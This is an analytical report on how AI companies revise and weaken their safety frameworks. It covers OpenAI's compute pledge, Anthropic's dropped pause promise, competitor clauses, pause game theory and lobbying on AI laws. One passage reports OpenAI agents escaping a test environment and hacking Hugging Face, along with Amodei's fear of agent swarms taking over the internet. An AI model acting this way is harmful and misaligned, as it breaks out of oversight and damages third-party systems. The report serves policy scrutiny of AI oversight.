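Anthropic's language model, Claude, helped with the first round of coding, and other Claude models checked samples of the results. Zhu designed the rules, settled the disputed cases and was the only human coder. Anthropic is one of the seven companies assessed, so its own model helped to judge it. Zhu reports no sign that this favoured Anthropic, but only a second human coder could settle the question, and Zhu has released the materials that coder would need.

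The coders agreed well on whether a commitment had changed and in which direction, but less on whether the company had announced the change. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, two Claude models scored about 0.6 against Zhu's final codes, below the 0.667 that the scale's inventor requires for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreement was over whether a change was announced or partly announced, which affects the strict rate. In the sample the models checked, their strict rates were 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%, so another coder might change the headline figure by a few points.

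When Zhu re-examined the cases on which coders had disagreed, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Counting whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments lowers the strict rate to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. For single commitments, it is safe to say that most material changes are hard to find from the company's own account, but the exact percentages are less certain. Nobody has run the same test on other companies' policies, such as banks' risk policies, so it is impossible to tell whether AI companies are unusually bad at disclosing such changes.

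Silent changes are also not secret ones. In most cases both versions are public, and a patient reader could do what Zhu did.

### Rules that are hard to break

A company can easily keep a rule that requires very little, so it matters what the rules contain as well as whether companies follow them. Stelling and colleagues scored only the content of the frameworks, using 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Commitments worded as "we will" scored higher than those worded as "we may consider".

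In the latest version of the study, Anthropic scores 34% and OpenAI 33%. The Emirati company G42 is third with 24%, followed by Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each), xAI and Nvidia (16% each), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). The researchers worked at SaferAI and disclose that the non-profit helped G42 write its framework. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which still contained the promise to pause, not for the current text.

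No company scored above 50% on whether it would stop development if its safeguards fell short. xAI was one of four that scored 50%. Its framework says it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". This rule would be hard to break, because "may" doesn't require xAI to shut anything down.

Revisions can make it harder to tell when a company has broken its own safety rules. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in some cases. By August it had dropped the first commitment and changed the second to "may notify". Google DeepMind's framework used to name three internal councils that could review its decisions, and now refers to an "appropriate governance function". The researchers lowered both companies' scores for changes like these, pointing out that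 when a company doesn't explain a change, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has learned something or merely weakened its promise.

Graders don't fully agree on which companies have the best frameworks. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind the same grade, C+, but Stelling and colleagues placed Google DeepMind far below the other two and just behind Meta. They attribute such differences to their narrower focus on explicit commitments, where Google DeepMind's discretionary wording lowers its score.

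A company that copied the best provision any of the twelve companies in the study had adopted on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. But some of those provisions may be easy to promise. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the leading five, and the researchers note that such companies may face less pressure to carry out what they write.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

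Companies also make safety promises outside their frameworks, and these may have no version history. In July 2023 OpenAI started a team called Superalignment to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company said in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Compute is computing power, mostly from specialised chips, and researchers inside a lab compete for it. Ten months later OpenAI disbanded the team.

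The two leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024) draws on interviews with about six people familiar with the team's work. All of them said the team never received anything close to the promised 20%. It got far less in the ordinary quarterly budget, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets.

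Five of them said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. One said the shortage had existed from the start. The sources stayed anonymous because they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company, which makes their account harder to check, but they agreed on the main point. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. A New Yorker investigation later put the team's share at 1–2% of compute, according to a summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. It is unclear from the summary what total that percentage is based on.

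The pledge was for a fixed amount, 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's computing power then grew tenfold, the entire pledge would come to 2% of the new total. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team whether to expect 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1–2% for three years and the bulk of it in the fourth.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and wrote that the company needed to keep "elevating" its safety work. They described an approach with more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones. That summer, five US senators asked in a *Letter to OpenAI*, from Senator Brian Schatz's office, what steps the company was taking to keep its pledge to dedicate 20% of its computing to safety research or, if it wasn't doing so, what the real percentage was.

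OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told US lawmakers that the company would continue to uphold its promise to allocate 20% to safety-related research over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). OpenAI added that it had always intended the commitment to cover safety work across the company, not just one team. It gave no figure in the letter for what it had used so far. Altman also publicly reaffirmed the pledge, as "at least 20%" for safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*.

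The original announcement partly supports OpenAI. In it, OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected "many teams to contribute", so computing power used elsewhere in the company could count. However, OpenAI also said the purpose was "superintelligence alignment", which is much narrower than safety-related research. Testing a current chatbot for dangerous answers is safety work, but it doesn't necessarily help anyone control a system smarter than people. By the summer of 2024, OpenAI was describing a broader promise than the one it had made, while maintaining that nothing had changed. It can still say it hasn't broken the original promise, because the four years run until July 2027.

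### Revision as learning

Companies have a good reason to revise their rules. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI*, compares early frameworks to a minimum viable product, the rough first version that a technology company releases to learn from its use. Nuclear regulators can quantify the risk from a limited set of ways a reactor core might be damaged. Nobody can do that for a future AI system that helps people make biological weapons, because no such system exists to study and there are no accidents to count.

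Mature methods could take decades to develop, and Karnofsky doubts that either halting AI or leaving it unregulated until then is a good idea. He would rather have companies publish something vague and preliminary, try it, notice what goes wrong and fix it. On this view, critics should worry less about missing rigour and look more at how often companies revise their frameworks, and whether they list the important open questions and eventually resolve them.

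Companies said in advance that they would revise their frameworks. Google DeepMind called its first one "exploratory" and expected it to "evolve significantly", and METR lists plans for updating among the common elements of frameworks. Revision is now routine, with twelve companies publishing or updating a framework in 2025 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report*).

Karnofsky's argument answers much of the criticism of low scores. Stelling and colleagues themselves say that low scores may be natural in such a young field. SaferAI's chief executive, Siméon Campos, told Semafor that at first the companies "weren't even writing down their plans". Karnofsky's argument also means that a weakened rule isn't damning in itself, because a rule written before anyone has tried it may well require something useless or unworkable.

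The argument that companies should revise their rules as they learn doesn't excuse doing so silently. A company that finds a rule doesn't work can say which rule and why, so that other companies can learn from it too. Anthropic's redlines suggest this isn't hard. The argument also doesn't explain why so many companies lack provisions their peers already have. The gap is widest in governance, where the median company scores 20% and a company that copied the best existing provisions would score 75%. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so a lab doesn't need new science to appoint them. Nor does the argument apply to xAI's missing model card, which wasn't a revision of a rule.

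By Karnofsky's tests, the companies have a mixed record. Anthropic has revised its policy often, but Zhu found only one version each from Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and Nvidia, which shows little iteration. The record looks worse on open questions. Anthropic stopped promising to keep a list of capabilities whose proper thresholds and safeguards were still unclear, a list very close to what Karnofsky wanted companies to write down. OpenAI's first framework had a workstream for identifying new categories of risk, but no company commits to a process for finding them in the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored, which include OpenAI's current one.

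The argument is weakest as a defense of how OpenAI handled its computing pledge. OpenAI may have had good reasons to shift its effort from future systems to the models it was building, and Altman and Brockman offered some. But in that case it would have changed its mind, and it told the senators that it was keeping its original promise.

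## Why do companies that call for a slowdown no longer promise to stop alone?

Unlike OpenAI with its computing pledge, Anthropic openly dropped its best-known promise. Until version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on February 24, 2026, the policy implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't keep its models' risks acceptable. Less than seven months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported him.

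These companies broadly agree that slowing down would be good if everyone did it, but useless or harmful if one company did it alone. That may be true, but it is also a convenient belief for a company to hold, because it means the company doesn't have to slow down until its rivals do.

### The old promise and its footnote

Version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, publicly committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risks acceptable. It grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels, each stricter than the one before. Anthropic activated the third level that same month, mainly to stop people with modest resources from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. It had left the higher levels largely undefined. If a model had needed a higher level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have had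 to pause.

The promise always had an exception, though, and GovAI traces how it changed. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI could help prevent. From October 2024, it could loosen them if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate the risk. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers seem to have taken the promise as binding. GovAI faults Anthropic for not correcting them.

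So version 3.0 changed less than it seems, at least for the case that worries Anthropic most, a careless rival. Anthropic could have kept going in that case under the old policy, and it still can. But it used to start from strict safeguards, which it could relax if a rival was careless. It now starts from the safeguards it already has, and promises stricter ones only if its rivals have them or it is well ahead. Anthropic therefore no longer has to draw attention to itself by invoking an exception.

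### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic attributed the change partly to its tests, which were less conclusive than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Governments had moved slowly, and Anthropic found it hard to press them with such uncertain evidence. Some of the strictest safeguards may also be beyond any single company. The research institute RAND says that the level of security meant to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

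Another justification, according to GovAI, is that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because it might then have to adopt very costly safeguards or pause. Holden Karnofsky, who had earlier defended rough early frameworks as a way to learn, led the rewrite and described its biggest change as the move away from an implied promise to pause.

None of these reasons alone justifies dropping the promise. When tests are unclear, a company can assume the worst, as Anthropic did when it activated its third safety level. It can also wait for a safeguard that doesn't exist yet, as the old policy implied. Waiting is a bad choice only if pausing alone does no good, so the case for version 3.0 depends on that claim. Anthropic argues that if one company paused, careless developers would set the pace and the paused company would lose its ability to do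 safety research. It also acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

### What Anthropic still promises

A competitor clause makes a safeguard in a safety framework depend on what rival developers do. Anthropic put three in an appendix to version 3.0 of its framework, and all three remain in the July 2026 version.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and no rival is close | To delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
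| Every rival with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those rivals' overall protection, delaying if necessary |
| A rival has a clearly better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the rival | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table has no row for a close race in which at least one rival is careless. Anthropic's whole argument is about that situation, but it promises no delay there. Its promise to match careful rivals applies only if there is strong evidence that every rival is careful, so one careless developer would release Anthropic from it.

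In April 2026, after readers pointed out unclear wording, Anthropic added that it remains free to pause in other cases, and it now writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in them. Anthropic says this clarifies something that was already true. It presumably was, since a company can always be more careful than it promised to be, but being free to pause does not commit Anthropic to pausing.

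Anthropic has also changed its definition of a highly capable model. In February it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In July it clarified that progress as a whole has to speed up. If AI tools made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other obstacles kept the overall pace of progress steady, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed. It reasons that the steady pace might well continue rather than give way to runaway acceleration.

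Two months later, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. That sounds a lot like what Anthropic designed the threshold to detect, although "drastically faster" isn't a measurement. Even if one of its models had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would not be obliged to delay while OpenAI was close behind.

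Anthropic replaced its promise to stop alone with new disclosure duties. It must publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security and other safeguards, and report whether it meets them. It can change the goals, though it says it will try not to lower one just because it can't reach it. By April 2026 it had met two goals. One only required launching some ambitious security research projects, and Anthropic has since replaced it with more detailed goals.

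Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its released models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk, including those it uses for large-scale autonomous research. It has to estimate how much risk remains after its safeguards and explain why the benefits justify that risk. It may conclude that AI systems like its own impose a high risk on the world and still go ahead, partly because its rivals would impose much of that risk anyway. In that case, it must describe what it did to encourage regulation. If the argument about rivals plays a major role, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, must approve the report. Readers could then use a single document to check whether Anthropic's lobbying is consistent with its reason for not pausing.

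The rules on outside review are weaker. Anthropic has to get an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. Anthropic's officers, board or trust decide whether the omissions are that serious. Since April the trust can also demand a review, and it must approve the reviewers. But in July, Anthropic went from promising the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance to promising it to at least 200 employees, because some of the material is highly sensitive.

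GovAI's main complaint about these measures is that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. GovAI suggests firmer promises, such as a minimum number of staff working on the Roadmap's goals. The collective-action argument doesn't justify rejecting this suggestion, because a company can hire safety staff without falling far behind its competitors.

### The other companies' competitor clauses

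Like Anthropic, OpenAI has tied its safeguards to those of its rivals. In its April 2025 framework, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that the change didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

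Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 left the company more discretion. It described some safeguards as recommendations for the industry, and said that Google DeepMind's own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The company did not promise to announce such a decision, and it set no standard of evidence for making one. Meta's framework of the same month was less explicit about depending on competitors. Meta committed to stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and the company couldn't reduce the risk. If a rival's model already gave the same help, Meta could argue that its own model did not meet that test.

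OpenAI's clause is the most demanding of these for a company that wants to relax its rules, because OpenAI would have to tell the public that it was lowering its standards in response to a rival. Anthropic's clauses mainly commit it to doing more when its rivals do more, and it has fewer standards left to lower.

These dates complicate the charge that Anthropic started a race to the bottom in February 2026. The company broadened its exception in October 2024, four months before Google DeepMind's clause and six months before OpenAI's. If the companies were copying one another, they began well before version 3.0.

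### What the calls for a slowdown require of others

In a blog post on June 4, 2026, Anthropic made its first explicit call for the world to have the option of a pause, though it did not call for one to begin. Co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute, wrote the post. Quartz (2026) describes their proposal as a way for leading developers and governments to slow down or temporarily pause together. Anthropic's immediate plan was to study the idea with others, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026).

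On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case a slowdown became necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signatories wrote that no lab could step back alone because of "intense competitive pressure". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording.

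Yet competition evidently doesn't rule out every lone pause, because OpenAI had just paused alone. A week earlier it had revealed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Altman said that this forced OpenAI to pause training. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) later described it as a pause in parts of frontier-model development. Stopping some work after an accident is a much smaller step than waiting, perhaps for years, for safeguards that nobody has invented. Still, OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost its place at the frontier by pausing, since it released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 to talk of a "generational leap".

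Three days after that release, Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". In his view, no lab has solved alignment (getting AI systems to try to do the right thing by human standards) or monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety bars, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. This wording is stronger than that of Anthropic's policy, but OpenAI decides what "as needed" means. Pachocki also sees a strong argument for continuing, because people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend themselves against dangerous AI. He says OpenAI directs its research towards self-improving AI because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier.

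Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, set out a legislative programme in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He wrote that OpenAI would slow or stop work on systems it couldn't sufficiently safeguard, and that its Preparedness Framework required this. The framework does require safeguards during development for the most dangerous models, but its competitor clause makes that requirement less firm than Lehane suggests.

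Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* the following weekend. In 2023, he thought slowing down made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He argues that models are now a rich source of evidence, and that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. The Hugging Face break-in also alarmed him. He fears that within six to twelve months, a similar swarm of agents, more capable but no better behaved, could take over the internet.

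Amodei's plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic commits to this whether or not others do.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes that difficult.
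3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic commits on its own only to the evaluators, and all the limits on speed depend on others acting. Amodei also says that pacing means taking "adequate time" to make models safe, with outsiders to confirm it, rather than halting training or technical progress. This definition doesn't specify how much time is adequate.

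Altman agreed with the essay and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk replied "Dario is right", which supports the argument but not any particular policy, as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The New Indian Express opinion column *Who gets to set AI's speed?* notes that none of the three named a rate of progress they would accept, so their endorsements required nothing of them. That is a little unfair to Altman, since admitting evaluators places some burden on a company, but the column is right that none of them committed to a speed.

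The column also questions whether anyone could enforce a limit on self-improvement. Amodei models the limit on SALT, the Cold War talks that limited American and Soviet missiles. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions. Inspectors inside the building might be able to tell the difference, which makes the evaluators the most useful part of the plan so far, but someone would still have to decide what they should measure.

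### The antitrust suit

Competitors who agree to limit what they produce risk breaking US antitrust law. Amodei therefore wants a waiver that would let the labs discuss limits. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

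The vagueness that makes the leaders' statements poor commitments may help the companies in court, because statements with no limit, date or penalty are hard to read as an agreement to restrict output. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators within days, but letting evaluators in doesn't by itself restrict what a company produces.

Critics doubt that the companies need an antitrust waiver. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. Altman has said that safety work doesn't need to wait for a waiver. A law that limited every developer would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies wouldn't have to make agreements with each other. The legal risk therefore gives a company that wants a slowdown another reason to ask for legislation.

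### The argument as a game

A simple game with invented numbers makes the collective-action argument easier to test. Two developers each decide whether to pause or continue. In each cell, the first number is developer A's payoff and the second is developer B's.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. Continuing is better by 1 in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both continue and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which is what Axios called the labs' situation. A promise to pause alone doesn't help the company that makes it, because its rival will continue and get 4.

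If a government imposes a fine of *p* on any developer that continues, continuing yields 4 − *p* if the other developer pauses and 1 − *p* if it doesn't. Pausing is better in both cases when *p* is greater than 1. Both developers then pause, and each gets 3 instead of 1 without paying the fine, so a company that believes it is in this game should want the fine.

The fine also has to be likely. If the government catches offenders with probability *q*, the expected fine is *q* × *p*, which must exceed 1. A fine of 3 with a one-in-four chance of detection comes to 0.75, which isn't enough. Amodei's evaluators would raise the chance of detection, but they can't fine anyone. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison with bank supervision, arguing that supervisors influence banks only because serious government penalties back them. Bank examiners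 also work for the supervisor, as The New Indian Express points out, while a lab would invite and contract its own evaluators.

The game so far leaves out the danger that the companies warn about. Suppose that if either developer continues, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe in which each loses 10, for an expected loss of 1.5 each. A developer that continues alone now gets 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, which is less than the 3 it would get if both paused. But if its rival continues, pausing doesn't remove the danger, and the developer gets −1.5 by pausing and −0.5 by continuing. Each developer now wants to do whatever the other does. They need trust more than they need a fine, and inspectors who could prove that both had paused might be enough.

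*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar shift in a more detailed model of two states, which is the source of the 15%. When losing control would do little harm, both states race. As the potential harm rises, each would at first pause only if it could trust the other to, and eventually both pause even without that trust. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a pause currently looks limited but is growing. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which isn't neutral on the question, and their result depends on how harmful a state believes a catastrophe would be.

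This is a problem for executives who warn of catastrophe and say they are trapped in a prisoner's dilemma. The more seriously they take their own warnings, the less they should expect to gain by racing ahead of a rival that has paused, and the more willing they should be to pause on proof that others will. Anthropic's competitor clauses fit this version of the game fairly well. But if every company promises to be careful once the others are, they can all keep that promise and continue until one of them moves first.

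### Was the old promise worth keeping?

GovAI argues that a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible sign that the company thought the danger was serious, and might have pushed governments to act. A report in which Anthropic admits to high risk and releases the model anyway won't have the same effect. The game doesn't account for this, because it also assumes that a lone pause changes only the two payoffs.

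In the original game, before the danger was added, a company that pauses alone gives up 1 in each round, and an enforceable rule would be worth 2 to it in each later round. If there are five later rounds, pausing for one round is worthwhile on average as long as it has more than a 10% chance of bringing about such a rule, which is not a high bar. But this calculation leaves out Anthropic's main worry, that a company that falls behind may never catch up and may lose its influence on everyone else. OpenAI's pause in July suggests that this worry is exaggerated for short pauses, but the worry is much more plausible for long ones.

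The defenders also argue that dropping the promise was candid. GovAI considers three options Anthropic had. It could have kept the promise and paused, and so fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception when the time came, which would have given it an incentive to play down the extra risk from its models. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, as it did. GovAI prefers the third option, partly because it had never thought Anthropic likely to pause.

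Strictly speaking, Anthropic didn't break its promise, because it withdrew the promise before having to keep it. But critics are right that it let people believe the commitment was firmer than it was. The withdrawal still damaged trust, because a company that drops a promise as the hard cases approach gives people less reason to rely on its next one. GovAI also fears that other companies will use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own rules without adding anything like the Risk Reports. In April 2026, less than two months after version 3.0, Meta loosened its rule on releasing high-risk models, but the timing alone doesn't show that it was following Anthropic.

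The political scientist Dave Karpf makes a broader objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf says Amodei is worried, but not enough to delay the sale. Raising money is part of staying in the race, so the sale is consistent with Amodei's argument. But it will also add shareholders with an interest in speed, making the company's own restraint harder to rely on.

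### Lobbying as a test of the argument

A company that says it can't stop alone has good reason to support rules that would stop everyone. GovAI drew this conclusion soon after version 3.0 appeared, and judged that Anthropic's lobbying fell short of what its own reasoning implied, though it acknowledged the difficult political climate. Since then Anthropic has drafted a bill, and Amodei has called regulation of all US frontier companies the "most effective method of pacing". *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, quotes this to attack it, arguing that such rules would crush smaller competitors and leave Anthropic and the other large labs in charge.

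The game shows why this suspicion is reasonable. Developer A gets 1 with no rule, 3 if a rule binds both developers, 4 if it binds only the rival, and 0 if it binds only A. So a self-interested company will favour rules that restrain others more than itself, and may sincerely fear a law that leaves some rivals free. Its support for a rule is good evidence for the collective-action argument only if the rule would restrain the company and has penalties that are large and likely enough to matter.

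Musk's public support for a slowdown may conflict with his private lobbying. According to The New Indian Express, the heads of Meta, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceXAI telephoned President Trump in August 2026 and blocked a proposal for an industry self-regulator, arguing that it would entrench the top three labs. Musk endorsed Amodei's essay the next month. This account comes from a single opinion column, and someone can want a slowdown and still think that a particular regulator would be unfair. If the account is accurate, though, Musk's call affected the industry's speed far more than his endorsement did.

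## Have companies supported laws that would require what they say they already do?

If the labs believe their argument about competition, they should usually welcome a law that makes every developer do what they already do. Between 2022 and mid-2026, legislators in Europe and three American states drafted several such laws. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed or tried to weaken the early ones, while Anthropic gave one of them hesitant support. OpenAI later began supporting state laws, though these mostly require less than the bill it had opposed.

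### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act focused on the uses of AI and placed heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Legislators then argued for much of 2022 and 2023 over general-purpose models, which people can put to almost any use. The final act requires developers of these models to document them and to inform the businesses that build on them. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce severe risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

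Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used documents to show that OpenAI had tried to weaken the E.U.'s planned AI law while publicly calling for stronger guardrails. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI argued that models like GPT-4 should face strict obligations only once someone adapted them for a particular use. It also pushed to delay transparency requirements and limit liability for general-purpose models. Google DeepMind also lobbied against the "high-risk" label for such models, and Google wanted the rules to apply further down the value chain. Meta sought an exemption for open-source systems. The institute found no public position from Anthropic or from xAI, which Musk founded only in 2023.

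These companies were not yet opposing rules that matched their own, because in 2022 none of them had a safety framework, and the White House commitments came a month after Perrigo's article. OpenAI also had a fair point that a category designed for software such as hiring tools might suit a general-purpose model badly. But only the developer can test a model for dangerous abilities before anyone else gets it. Shortly after asking European lawmakers to put the strict duties elsewhere, OpenAI promised the White House that it would do such testing.

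The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories that develop the most powerful models must have a safety framework, assess severe risks and report incidents. By then Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all had frameworks, and xAI had a draft. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act.

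Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is weak evidence that a company supports the AI Act, because the act applies to companies whether or not they sign, and signing gives them an easier way to show that they comply. Meta refused to sign, but the act still requires it to test its models.

### What SB 1047 would have added to the Seoul promises

California's SB 1047 offers a better test, because OpenAI, Google and Meta made similar promises in Seoul while the state legislature was debating the bill. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and the Senate approved it 32 to 1 in May, the month of the Seoul summit. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks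 on critical infrastructure.

The table compares the Seoul text, as AGORA reproduces it, with the final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

| | Seoul promise, May 2024 | SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Publish a framework by the summit in France | Have a plan before training starts and publish a redacted copy |
| Testing | Assess risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training | Assess risks before release and keep records that would let others repeat the tests |
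| Holding back | Don't develop or deploy a model if its risks can't be kept below the company's thresholds | Don't release a model, or use it except for training and evaluation, if it poses an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm |
| Security | Invest in protecting unreleased model weights | Take reasonable precautions against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers |
| Outside checks | Explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" | Hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 |
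| Incidents | Work toward sharing information | Report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours |
| Shutdown | No specific promise | Be able to shut down training and every copy the developer controls |
| Whistleblowers | No specific promise | Let staff report dangers to the state without retaliation |

The Seoul promises and SB 1047 overlap heavily in the first four rows. The Seoul promise is stricter in one respect, because it covers developing a dangerous model, while SB 1047 would have let a company keep training and evaluating one. The last four rows contain duties that the companies had promised only vaguely or not at all, so a company could have kept its Seoul promises and still objected to parts of the bill.

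SB 1047 would also have let a judge decide whether a risk was unreasonable if the attorney general sued a developer. In Seoul, by contrast, each company agreed to set its own thresholds and judge for itself whether its models stayed below them.

By July 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a smaller developer, Magic, had published frameworks, while Meta and xAI had only promised to. The bill's central requirement therefore resembled something OpenAI and Google already had.

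### What OpenAI, Google and Meta said against it

In June, about five weeks after the Seoul summit, Meta wrote to Wiener that the bill was "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", because nobody had benchmarks for the kind of safety testing it required (Washington Examiner, *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*). But Meta had signed a text in Seoul stating that it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has crossed a company's thresholds.

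Meta can reply that the Seoul text gave it until the following February to write a framework and let it revise its approach as the science developed. Meta also objected that summer to a stricter bill than the one that passed. The earlier version required tests that gave "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe, which legislators later softened to "reasonable care", so Meta's objection was stronger then than it would have been in August.

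Google warned lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). It registered its position as "oppose unless amended", which left room for a version it could accept. Google, too, wanted California to align its rules with federal efforts.

OpenAI sent its letter on August 21, three months after it signed the Seoul commitments and after the legislature had narrowed the bill. OpenAI (2024) supported the goal of developing frontier models safely but argued that only the federal government should regulate them. It wrote that chemical, biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, which federal agencies have the expertise to handle. It feared that states would compete with those agencies for scarce specialists, and that a patchwork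 of state laws would drive engineers and companies out of California. It thought states should handle issues like deepfakes and bias in hiring.

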